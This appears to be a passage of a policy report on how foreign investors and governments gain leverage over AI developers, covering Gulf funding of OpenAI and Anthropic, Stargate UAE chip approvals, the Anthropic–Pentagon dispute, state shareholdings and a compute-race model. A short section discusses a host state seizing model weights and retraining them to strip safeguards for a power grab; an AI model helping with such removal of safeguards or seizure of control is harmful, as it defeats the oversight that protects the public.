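OpenAI's autumn round shows how far the columns can differ. *OpenAI in US$30 billion round talks with UAE funds, BlackRock* (The Business Times, 2026) describes the $10 billion only as a sum that one person said the funds had discussed. Investors later told Reuters that MGX took part in the funding (*OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*, CNA). Bloomberg's account, *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value* (Hindustan Times), names other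 investors in the first payment and says only that an Emirati group joined the round. Some or all of the Emirati money may therefore not yet have been paid.

Payment can take months even after a firm commitment. SoftBank, a private Japanese group, agreed early in 2026 to invest $30 billion in OpenAI and paid the last $10 billion in October. Until it has paid in full, a backer may be able to delay payment or ask for something in return.

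A developer can also depend heavily on an investor with a small stake. At the valuation OpenAI first sought, $10 billion would have bought about 0.7 per cent of the company but supplied a third of the $30 billion it hoped to raise. OpenAI then cut its target to between $15 billion and $20 billion. The same $10 billion would have supplied at least half of that, still for a stake below 1 per cent. A fund can therefore gain bargaining power when other investors withdraw, even if it buys no more shares.

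### Stargate UAE and the American chip approvals

Stargate UAE is a planned 1-gigawatt data centre within a planned 5-gigawatt campus near Abu Dhabi. G42 is building it with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. The companies announced it in May 2025 and promised the first 200 megawatts for 2026. Gulf Today's *UAE to build the world's largest set of AI data centres* (2025) cites an estimate by the analyst firm TrendForce that a server with 72 of Nvidia's GB300 chips draws about 140 kilowatts. At that rate, 200 megawatts would power about 1,400 servers, or 100,000 chips. The whole campus would power about 2.5 million chips, so the first phase is 4 per cent of the planned campus.

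Reports often confuse the two projects. Cabral (2026), in *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*, uses the name Stargate UAE for the whole 5-gigawatt campus. If the minister's $30 billion covers only 1 gigawatt, the cost per megawatt is five times what it would be if the sum covered the whole campus.

In June 2025, US officials had still not settled the security conditions or how to enforce the agreement, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *From Oil to AI*. Wccftech's *200MW of US-UAE's Jointly Planned 5GW AI Campus Is Coming Online Soon* reports that they approved the export of thousands of advanced chips in November. "Thousands" could mean far fewer than the 100,000 that the first phase needs, so an assessor should ask for the number in the licence. In January 2026, Xiao said that G42 had met conditions against diversion (passing chips to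 unapproved users) and unauthorised remote access, according to Il Denaro's *Tecnologia, per il campus di Abu Dhabi arrivano i chip di IA*. The first batch had arrived by May.

Construction has been fast but slower than promised. *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (Kamel, 2025) gives the schedule as of December 2025. In February Xiao went further and said that by the summer the UAE would be able to add 200 to 500 megawatts every quarter. In October the first 200 megawatts were almost finished but not complete, according to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial?*. Gulf News' *New update on Stargate UAE* reports that G42 said it had no confirmed completion dates for the rest.

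### Who can put pressure on whom

To put pressure on OpenAI, the UAE could cut the campus's power, refuse permits for new buildings or stay out of the company's next funding round. Cutting power would be the easiest to excuse, because the government could blame a shortage. At full capacity, the campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

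Carrying out these threats would also hurt the UAE. If OpenAI left, G42 would have to find other customers for an expensive site, and OpenAI would lose whatever computing it did there. The threats are weak while Abu Dhabi supplies a small part of OpenAI's compute, and they become stronger with every service that OpenAI cannot quickly run elsewhere.

The United States can withhold licences for later shipments, and the campus still needs about 96 per cent of its chips because only the first phase is near completion. The UAE could threaten to buy from China, its largest trading partner, but China would struggle to replace American supply on this scale. Segal reports that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing performance and China 15 per cent. American officials cannot easily recover exported chips, so their leverage is greatest before the large deliveries.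 Afterwards it depends on how soon the UAE needs newer chips.

OpenAI can withhold models and updates. *Abu Dhabi Crown Prince meets OpenAI's Sam Altman* (Khaleej Times, 2026) describes four agreements that Abu Dhabi bodies signed with the company on 2 November 2026. Officials will use its models to help check permit applications, and the state oil company ADNOC will use them in its operations. The more of this work depends on OpenAI, the more a refusal to supply updates would disrupt it. Segal warns that AI companies could cut off weaker states in a dispute over tax or regulation.

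War could take the capacity away from both sides. Drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE during the recent conflict with Iran, according to *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (Khaleej Times, 2026). *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that the country is replacing the single campus with smaller, hardened sites. These would be harder for an enemy to destroy, but inspectors would have more places to check for missing chips.

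On this evidence, the United States had the stronger position on the data centre in late 2026, because the UAE still needed nearly all the chips. Emirati funds had a better position with OpenAI on funding, because the company had postponed its share sale until at least 2027 and was looking for investors in a falling market.

### What possession of chips or weights adds

A state that rents access to a model over the internet loses that access if the developer closes the account. Chips in the state's own territory are harder to take away, and so are a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, which are needed to run it.

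| What the state physically holds | What it could do without permission | What would still limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Run models whose weights are public, or train its own | Repairs, software support and the supply of newer chips |
| Weights | Copy the model, pass it on or retrain it to remove safeguards | A lack of chips to run it widely, and no updates |
| Both | Run the model for any purpose, out of the developer's sight | The model's age, as others release better ones |

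The last row matters in Abu Dhabi. Under the November agreements, OpenAI's models run on chips inside the UAE, so their weights must be in the memory of machines there while the models run. Encryption and guards can make the weights difficult to copy, but they offer less protection against a government that controls the building and can take its time. The two American conditions that Xiao described deal with other people obtaining the chips or using them remotely. They would not stop the host from seizing the site, so an assessor should ask what would prevent a seizure.

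A copied model would lose its advantage as others caught up. If, as estimated, the compute needed for a given level of performance falls about threefold a year, rivals could match the copy after two years with a ninth of the original compute. But someone who wanted to seize power might need the copy for only a few weeks.

### The case for taking the money and the case against

In an internal message in July 2025, which *WIRED* obtained, Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar even though this would "enrich dictators", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*. He wrote that it was hard to run a business on the principle that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success". He had earlier argued that democracies must be able to set the terms on which powerful AI arrives. Anthropic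 had turned down Saudi money in 2024 on national security grounds, according to Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI*.

He argued for the change mainly on grounds of scale. He estimated that $100 billion or more in capital was available in the Middle East and thought Anthropic needed access to it to stay at the frontier. Particle.news' *Anthropic to Seek Gulf State Investments Despite Ethical Concerns*, a brief summary of press coverage, says he planned narrow, purely financial deals to keep investors from gaining leverage over the technology. A defender of the change could add that refusing the money would not keep it out of AI, since MGX could invest it in OpenAI or xAI instead.

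The argument that Anthropic needs Gulf money was stronger in 2025 than it is now. By the end of June 2026 the company had $112.4 billion in cash, equal to 80 per cent of all the money it had ever raised, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*. It has promised to spend far more than that on computing, but it could probably replace any single Gulf investor.

Critics can reply that a developer can come to depend on an investor that has no votes. A developer that expects to need more money has a reason to avoid decisions that would upset a large investor, even if the investor never asks for anything. The risk is greater when the investor's owners are also the developer's landlord and customers. Mubadala and G42 founded MGX, and Mubadala and a G42 subsidiary were parties to OpenAI's November agreements. OpenAI received its $11 billion the same week. These links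 do not show that one deal was made in return for another, but a dispute over any of the deals could affect the rest.

The reports describe no decision that a Gulf investor changed. This is weak evidence of independence, because executives can anticipate an investor's wishes without leaving much evidence that they did. One test is to compare a developer's public positions before and after it takes the money. In early 2025 Anthropic asked the American government for tighter controls on chip exports, as Frazier (2025) reports in *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*. The critics would have a strong point if Anthropic later argued for looser controls on exports to the Gulf and could give no good reason for the change, but their case would be weaker if it kept asking for strict controls that hurt its own investors.

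The critics have the better argument about OpenAI, which had to cut its fundraising target and has several other ties to Abu Dhabi. Non-voting investment looks less dangerous at Anthropic because the company has enough money to refuse a Gulf investor's demands.

### Judging a case

An assessor can work through these questions in order:

1. Which people decide for the state, and what other funds, companies and agencies do they run?
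2. How much money, power and equipment has arrived, and what conditions apply to the rest?
3. Which of the state's likely aims could the deal serve without any votes?
4. If the state withdrew tomorrow, how long could the developer continue, and how soon could it find a replacement?
5. What would the state lose at the same time, including chips it still needs?
6. Which chips and weights would stay in the state's hands after a break?
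7. Has the developer changed a policy in the state's favour, and did it have another reason?

The answer to the fourth question is often decisive. Suppose a developer has $12 billion in cash and spends $2 billion a month more than it earns, so its money will last six months. If it can find other investors in four months, it can refuse a state fund's demands. If the search takes eight months, it will run out of money and may have to give in, however few voting rights the fund has.

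| Usual error | What reveals it |
|---|---|
| Treating every foreign dollar as control | Other investors could replace the money in time, and the state has no other important tie to the developer |
| Treating every non-voting share as harmless | The same officials also decide on the developer's next funding, its data centre or large contracts |
| Assuming that a non-voting deal limits the state's votes for good | The state's funds can also buy shares that carry votes, such as the Class A shares that Anthropic offers to the public |
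| Counting announcements as support | Bank transfers, delivery records and meter readings fall short of the press releases |
| Reading a bargain into two deals in the same week | Drafts and messages show that each went ahead on its own terms |
| Looking only at the purchase of shares | The developer's models run on machines that the state can enter |

A government that screens foreign investments for national security risks may examine a purchase of shares without considering a data centre abroad. The assessor should therefore get the hosting contract and export licences as well as the investment agreement, and check whether the same people negotiated them.

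## Assessing favours from a developer's own government

A developer's own government can help it in more ways than a foreign state can. The government buys AI services, decides who may handle secret information, licenses exports and can penalise a competitor. Officials usually have ordinary reasons for doing these things, and a government that needs AI has to buy it from some company. An assessor has to find out whether support for the industry has become support for one developer.

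### The instruments and the records they leave

| Instrument | How it changes the contest | What record it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases | The winner gains revenue, experience and users who would find it costly to switch | Contract notices, tender documents and official reasons for skipping a competition |
| Security clearances | The holder can do classified work that rivals cannot | Application and approval dates, often unpublished |
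| Export licences | One company reaches foreign customers or equips foreign data centres first | Licence files, usually confidential |
| Permits and energy | One company's data centre opens earlier | Planning decisions, environmental reviews and queues for grid connections |
| Shareholdings | The company gets capital, and lenders may assume that the state will not let it fail | Investment agreements and company filings |
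| Diplomatic promotion | Foreign governments take one supplier more seriously | Delegation lists and embassy messages, but few traces of private conversations |
| Penalties on rivals | Customers move to competitors at no cost to the government | Orders and court files, though a spoken threat may leave nothing |

An assessor usually needs the rejected and pending applications as well as the file on the favoured company. A licence granted in 30 days looks normal until the assessor learns that four similar applicants waited 150. If the licensed chips earn $10 million a day, the 120-day head start is worth $1.2 billion to the company, but the government's accounts will show no payment.

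Much government support for AI is for the industry as a whole. The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 contained more than 90 policy actions, according to CBS News' *White House unveils U.S. strategic plan on AI*. Under the plan, the government would speed up the construction of data centres, which helps anyone who wants to build one. It would also limit its contracts to developers whose systems "allow free speech expression to flourish". That rule applies to every developer, but officials have to judge which systems meet it, and they could use that judgement to favour one developer.

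### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon involved purchases, clearances and penalties in turn. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By the summer of 2025, Anthropic had a Top Secret facility clearance, which took 18 months of vetting, and a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that Anthropic was also the first frontier developer to put models on classified government networks. A rival that applied for clearance only when a classified contract came up might have been more than a year too late.

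Throughout this period, Anthropic's terms for the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. Amodei wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

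The dispute then moved quickly:

- On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract.
- On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier on security grounds. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.
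- On 26 February Amodei refused in a public statement.
- On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.
- On 3 March Hegseth signed formal designations under two different laws.

Hegseth's two threats were hard to reconcile, since one implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it. The day after the formal designations, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the risk assessment, emailed Amodei about new contract language and said the two sides were "very close here".

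OpenAI gained most visibly, announcing its own agreement with the Pentagon at about the time of the break. In an internal memo that The Information published, Amodei alleged that the department disfavoured Anthropic because the company had not supported Trump and had supported AI regulation. He also dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's agreement as "safety theater". It is unclear how much of Anthropic's work went to OpenAI. In one documented case, a partner with a multi-million-dollar Anthropic contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

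### What the courts have decided

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Congress had required challenges under one of the laws to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The California court suspended the government's measures on 26 March. But on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation, citing an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

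| | California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on defence procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | "Any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Does the supplier need a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
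| Main reason the court found for the penalty | Anthropic's public criticism | Its refusal of a contract term |
| Result | The designation and the wider bans were unlawful | The exclusion stands, by two votes to one |

Most of the difference comes from the wording of the laws. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the D.C. Circuit majority, reasoned that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and could therefore "manipulate" what Claude does. Good intentions did not matter, because the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic replied that it could not switch off a model the department was already using. The majority answered that the department would need new versions, which Anthropic would also train.

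Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts because it appears beside words such as "sabotage". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), she also said that whoever replaces Anthropic must agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. National Law Review adds that the majority's reading could cover a software company merely because it can cut off customers who do not pay. If so, officials could use the label against almost any supplier, and a company would have to accept whatever terms they proposed to be safe from it.

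The courts also disagreed about why the government acted, and both relied on the years when the two sides got on well. The D.C. Circuit noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without punishment, so its speech was probably not the cause. The California court noted that the two limits had been in force for two years while the department praised Claude and cleared the company for classified work, so the limits were probably not the cause either. The department's contract policy and the publicity around the dispute both changed within weeks of each other in early 2026, so the department's treatment of another supplier that quietly refused the same term would be better evidence than anything in Anthropic's own history.

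As of November 2026, the department could remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. The D.C. Circuit's ruling did not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case.

### Who should decide on lawful military uses

The government's first argument is about accountability. Voters can replace a president, and Congress can tighten the law on surveillance or autonomous weapons, but neither can replace Anthropic's board. If every supplier added its own limits, the lawful things the army could do would depend on whose software it had bought. Such limits may also make a commander hesitate to rely on the system in an emergency, for fear that the supplier will object.

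Michael gave two reasons to expect objections. He said Anthropic's leaders had told officials in December 2025 that they would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Press reports in the court record identify the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to the use.

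Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), he argues that the California court gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Testing cannot remove all of that uncertainty. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

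Anthropic argues that a supplier can choose what it sells without deciding what the military does. Amodei acknowledged that military decisions belong to the department, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. A developer also knows more than its customer about where its model fails, so a limit on lethal autonomous use can be a warning about the product as well as a moral position. A promise to obey the law also protects people less when the law is out of date. Legislators who never imagined that a government could analyse everyone's records at once may have seen no need to forbid it.

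Anthropic can also answer the point about control. The limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude to do or enforce the limits technically. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other black-box model. If unpredictability makes a supplier a security risk, the suppliers that replaced Anthropic are risks too.

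Both sides accept that the department may switch to other suppliers. They disagree about whether it may also declare a supplier a security risk for refusing its terms and require others to stop using that supplier. Democratic accountability is a strong argument for letting the department choose its suppliers, but a weak one for Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic, for which the California court found no legal authority. A ban on Claude in contractors' defence work is harder to judge, because the contractors' software may end up in the department's own systems.

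Power could become concentrated if either side won outright. If an army cannot do without a developer's models, the developer could veto operations through its terms of use. A head of state who can punish any supplier for setting limits could remove one of the few outside obstacles to AI systems that obey him alone. Legislators could reduce both dangers by writing the limits themselves, since a law on autonomous weapons would bind the president and the department would not have to negotiate with each company.

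The episode also shows how expensive a penalty can be. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would eliminate between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers contacted it with worries about the label. Its reported valuation still rose above $900 billion after the exclusion, so investors evidently expected it to do well without the Pentagon. A smaller developer might have gone out of business before either ruling.

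### The government as a shareholder

The Trump administration has bought into private companies on a scale not seen recently outside a war or financial crisis. The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, counted stakes in 41 companies, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The Wall Street Journal, in an article published in Mint, counted 43 announced deals, including warrants (rights to buy shares later). The figures probably differ because Cato counted companies, the Journal counted deals, and they did so at different times.

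Estimates of the cost vary more. In February 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies put it at about $10 billion, and the Council on Foreign Relations later put it at around $30 billion. Some of this money has only been promised. The administration has announced stakes in nine quantum-computing companies, for example, but most of those deals have not closed.

The largest holding is in Intel, the chipmaker. In August 2025 Trump called for its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over past ties to China. Days later he announced that Tan had agreed to give the government a stake of about 10 per cent in return for up to $8.9 billion from the Commerce Department. This sequence makes it unclear whether Intel agreed freely, though the company also had a good reason to want the money. The stake's value peaked at $61 billion and later fell to roughly $41 billion.

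At that lower value, a 10 per cent rise in Intel's share price makes the government about $4 billion richer. The government also sets the rules for chip exports, buys computers and awards subsidies, and many of its decisions could move Intel's share price by that much. Tad DeHaven, a policy analyst at Cato, told CBS News that the government is supposed to be a neutral referee and now has a stake in some of the teams. This matters even if no official is corrupt, because when a choice between two suppliers is close, the one whose success also benefits the Treasury has an advantage.

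Defenders of the purchases reasonably argue that public money can secure supplies of chips and minerals that private investors neglect, and that taxpayers who bear the risk should share in any profit. Earlier governments also bought shares, notably in hundreds of banks and other financial institutions during the 2008 crisis. Congress authorised that programme, but DeHaven says the current purchases have gone ahead without its approval. Some stakes also carry control rights. The government's "golden share" in U.S. Steel, for instance, lets it veto certain corporate decisions.

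So far these stakes are mostly in suppliers of chips and materials. A proposal associated with OpenAI would extend public ownership to AI developers, with stakes of 5 per cent. At OpenAI's recent valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 5 per cent stake in it would be worth $62.5 billion, or a little under $200 for each person in the United States.

The main argument for government stakes in AI developers is that they would spread the gains. If AI systems replace many workers, income will move from workers to the owners of AI companies, and most people own little or no part of those companies. A public holding would give everyone a claim on the profits. Equal stakes in every leading developer would also avoid the worst part of the conflict of interest, because the government would have less reason to favour one of them.

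The conflict would remain in a different form, though. A government that owned 5 per cent of every leading developer would lose money whenever it slowed them all down for safety or helped a newcomer take their customers. Paying the dividends to the treasury would also add to the risk of a resource curse that Hadshar describes. A fund that pays its income directly to citizens, holds no votes and admits new developers by a fixed rule would answer most of these objections. But the government would still have an interest in keeping the industry profitable, because citizens would expect their payments to continue.

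### The White House and Nvidia's chief executive

The US government reportedly owned no part of Nvidia in November 2026, yet it helped to decide who ran the company. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, resigned that month after reports of extramarital affairs. US officials suspected one of the women of links to Chinese intelligence, according to *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026). Trump later said that, according to the attorney general, officials had found no evidence that Huang had broken the law. Congressional committees were still examining the affair and the suspected diversion of Nvidia's chips to China.

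Huang publicly offered to return, and Nvidia turned him down the same day, according to Head Topics' *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia caps a comeback bid*. CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* reports that administration officials then spent a weekend planning his return and gave the company assurances. An unnamed person told the Associated Press that Vice President JD Vance had presented Trump's case to the board. On Monday 23 November, the board voted unanimously to reinstate Huang.

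Trump told CNBC that Nvidia's board had done "what we wanted them to do", according to WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. This claim alone would prove little, because politicians have reasons to exaggerate their influence. Nvidia's own statement is better evidence. The company said that senior officials had given the board input, and that based on this input it was confident Huang's return posed no national security risk.

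The board had other reasons to change its mind. Many employees and investors had signed a petition for Huang's return, and the shares rose by more than 31 per cent on the day he came back. But the board already knew of the petition when it refused him. The government's assurance was new, and it removed an objection that no investor could have removed. White House intervention was therefore probably important, although nobody outside the board can say whether the directors would have given in to shareholders a few weeks later.

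A chief executive who owes his job partly to the president may find it harder to oppose him on export rules or on which developers get scarce chips. The administration also had to decide how strictly to investigate a company whose leader it had just vouched for. Trump said Nvidia should continue its internal investigation of its compliance with export controls, but the investigators report to the people who rehired Huang.

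Almost immediately afterwards, Semafor reported that Trump was weighing a government stake in Nvidia. The White House pointed to the CNBC interview, in which he said he would have "loved" to take a stake but worried about legal problems such as insider trading. Trump's financial disclosures show he personally holds tens of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia shares. A White House spokesman said outside institutions manage his investments independently, and denied that the effort to bring Huang back was a conflict of interest.

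### National champions in the United States, France and China

A national champion is a company that a government singles out for support as its representative in an industry. On 15 November 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the Trump administration planned to give this title to more than two dozen American AI companies, including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to CNA's *Trump administration to name Nvidia, other AI firms as US 'national champions'*, Reuters could not immediately verify the report, so an assessor should treat the list as a reported plan and look for the Commerce Department's official designations.

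The programme behind the plan would package American chips, models and other products for sale to foreign customers. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft* reports that designated companies could get faster export licences, government help abroad and federal financing. With more than two dozen members, the programme would not favour a single developer, but it could widen the gap between its members and everyone else, especially if newcomers could not join. The reported list includes Anthropic, which the Pentagon was excluding at the time, so one part of a government can promote a company while another part penalises it.

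France has concentrated its support much more, on Mistral AI, its leading developer of language models. Bpifrance, a state-owned investment bank, has invested in the company. In February 2025 President Emmanuel Macron urged television viewers to download Mistral's assistant instead of ChatGPT, and the armed forces ministry later signed a framework agreement with the company. Mistral has thus received capital, promotion and purchases from the same state. The best defence of this support is that France has no second developer of similar standing and Mistral competes with much larger American companies, so the support may add a competitor to the world market even if it concentrates the French one.

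China has spread its help more widely. In 2017 its science ministry assigned fields of AI to several companies, including self-driving to Baidu and medical imaging to Tencent. City governments have offered vouchers that reduce the cost of compute, and in 2025 state-owned funds from several cities invested in the developer Zhipu. When cities back different companies, more of them keep competing. But all these companies need the same state's permission to offer their models to the public. Counting the recipients therefore shows how open competition among developers is, but is little help in judging how much power the government has over all of them.

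### Telling open support from support for one company

European Union law on state aid asks whether a measure favours certain companies over others in a comparable position, given what the measure is for. The same comparison works for an assessor anywhere:

1. Did officials publish the conditions before they knew who would benefit, and can they state them without describing one company?
2. Which other companies meet the conditions now, and how long would the next one need to qualify?
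3. Did similar applicants get similar terms, and did they wait about as long?
4. Does the purpose of the support explain any difference in treatment?
5. Can officials withdraw the support at will, and have they threatened to?
6. Does the government, or anyone who took the decision, own part of a company that gained?

The second question identifies support that is open to every developer on paper but available to only one in practice. Suppose a government offers cheap electricity to any developer with 100,000 advanced chips already installed. If one developer has 120,000 and the next largest has 60,000, only the first benefits. If the purpose is to relieve the grid, officials could offer the same price per chip to everyone, and they would need to explain why if they refused.

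| Case | Provisional answer | Evidence that could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Faster permits for data centres | Open | One company's projects wait much less than comparable ones |
| The Pentagon's "any lawful use" term | Open in form, since it applies to every supplier | The department quietly grants another supplier an exception |
| The exclusion of Anthropic | Aimed at one company, which helps its rivals | Other suppliers that refuse the term receive the same label |
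| The reported national champions plan | Open to a group | Companies outside the group meet the conditions but cannot join |
| The stake in Intel | For one company, within a wider programme of chip investments | The government offered comparable chipmakers similar terms |
| Assurances about Huang | For one company | Officials have given other boards similar assurances in similar cases |
| French support for Mistral | For one company in effect | A second French developer qualifies and gets the same help |

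A government can still be justified in supporting one company, for example when only that company can do urgent work. Officials should then be able to say what the work is, why nobody else could do it and when they will reopen the competition. Without an end date, a temporary exception can become permanent, because the chosen company gains experience and security clearances that make it the only qualified bidder next time.

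## Estimating whether the support would decide which developer leads

Outside support decides which developer leads only if the result would have been different without it. A developer that receives $20 billion might have raised most of that sum elsewhere, and its rivals might raise more in response. An assessor therefore has to compare what would probably happen with the support and without it.

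### What the support adds

Suppose developers A and B each have compute worth $20 billion, and a backer gives A another $20 billion worth. If other investors would have given A $15 billion anyway, the backer has added only $5 billion. By this test, an investor who bought shares in Anthropic's heavily oversubscribed sale probably added little. A backer who supplies scarce chips may add more, because nobody else may be able to supply them in time.

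The same deal can also change B's resources. If A receives chips that B would otherwise have bought, B ends up with fewer chips. If the deal alarms B's investors, they may give B more money.

The best evidence of what would have happened without the support usually comes from before the deal, such as competing offers, the developer's earlier financing plans and the supplier's waiting list. Executives' later statements are weaker evidence because they have reasons to overstate a backer's importance when thanking it and to understate it when answering a regulator.

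### From resources to a chance of winning

Economists often model contests with a formula named after Gordon Tullock, who studied competition for political favours. With two contestants, it is:

A's chance of winning = a^r / (a^r + b^r)

Here a is A's resources and b is B's, in the same unit. The exponent r sets how strongly resources affect the result. At r = 0 each side has an even chance whatever its resources, and as r rises the richer side's chance of winning approaches 100 per cent. If A has twice B's resources, its chance is about 67 per cent at r = 1, 80 per cent at r = 2 and about 94 per cent at r = 4.

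Only the ratio of a to b matters, so halving B's resources helps A as much as doubling A's own. A government that delays a rival's data centre could therefore affect the race as much as a very large investor.

The table applies the formula at r = 2 to the $20 billion deal. Resources are in billions of dollars.

| Circumstances | A and B without the deal | A and B with the deal | A's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
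| Nobody else would have funded A | 20 and 20 | 40 and 20 | Rises from 50 to 80 per cent |
| Others would have given A $15 billion | 35 and 20 | 40 and 20 | Rises from 75 to 80 per cent |
| Others would have given A $15 billion, and the deal leads B's investors to add $10 billion | 35 and 20 | 40 and 30 | Falls from 75 to 64 per cent |
| Nobody else would have funded A, and the deal costs B chips worth $10 billion | 20 and 20 | 40 and 10 | Rises from 50 to 94 per cent |

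With more contestants, the denominator is the sum of every contestant's resources, each raised to the power r. If A has twice the resources of each of two rivals, its chance at r = 2 is 4/6, or 67 per cent, compared with 80 per cent against one rival. An assessor who leaves out a serious competitor will therefore overstate the effect of the support.

Nobody has measured r for AI development. It should be high if larger training runs reliably produce better models, and if the leader attracts the customers and staff it needs to stay ahead. It should be low if success depends on a few unpredictable ideas, or if ideas spread quickly to poorer developers. It also depends on what counts as winning, because luck may decide who has the best model next month, while resources matter more to who is ahead after five years.

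Past results allow a rough estimate of r. If a developer with twice its rival's compute had been ahead 80 per cent of the time, its odds of leading would be four to one, which implies r = 2. But the record is short, and a developer that leads today is likely to lead tomorrow, so a year of daily results contains far fewer than 365 independent observations. It is safer to try several values of r and see whether the conclusion changes.

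### From extra compute to months of lead

A developer's chance of winning doesn't measure how far ahead it would be. For illustration, suppose a developer's pace of progress is proportional to the square root of its compute, and A has twice as much compute as B for a year. A then works 1.41 times as fast. In that year it makes as much progress as B would make in 1.41 years, so B needs another 0.41 years, or about five months, to reach the same point.

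The square root is an exponent of 0.5. For any exponent k, doubling compute gives a lead of 12 × (2^k − 1) months after a year:

| Exponent | A's speed relative to B's | Lead after a year | Basis for the exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 1.17 | 2 months | Researchers' guesses about working with less compute |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 5 months | A middle assumption in forecasts of automated research |
| 0.75 | 1.68 | 8 months | Illustration only |
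| 1 | 2 | 12 months | Progress exactly proportional to compute |

The first two exponents come from *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), a paper for Forethought. Its median assumptions give compute and researchers' labour an exponent of 0.5 each. The paper also cites interviews for the AI 2027 forecast, in which AI researchers guessed that having a tenth of the compute would slow their progress by 40 per cent, which implies an exponent of about 0.22. Both exponents apply to the compute developers use for experiments, and both are based on opinion.

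Growth rates provide a cross-check for the compute that goes into training itself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports that the compute in notable training runs has grown about 4.5 times a year. Multiplying this by the threefold yearly gain from better algorithms gives a 13.5-fold improvement each year. At that rate, doubling the training compute equals a little over three months of progress. The doubling gives this lead only once, whereas in the table A's lead keeps growing for as long as it has more compute.

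### How quickly others have caught up

The lag between closed models and open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download, indicates how long a lead lasts before the public has something similar. The research institute Epoch AI compares models on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. It found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, compared with its previous estimate of three months. A five-month lead from doubled compute would thus be about as long as the existing lag.

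Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months as of October 2026, and cyber offence matters more to a seizure of power than average performance across tests. *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones, perhaps partly because testers ran the open models through outside providers that degraded them.

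The estimated lag also depends on how it is measured. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found a lag of 3.4 months for GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, by checking when a closed model first reached the same score. But by that June, the best closed model was nine points ahead. Epoch's average gap was eight points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. An assessor worried about exclusive access should look at the gap to the best model as well as the time lag.

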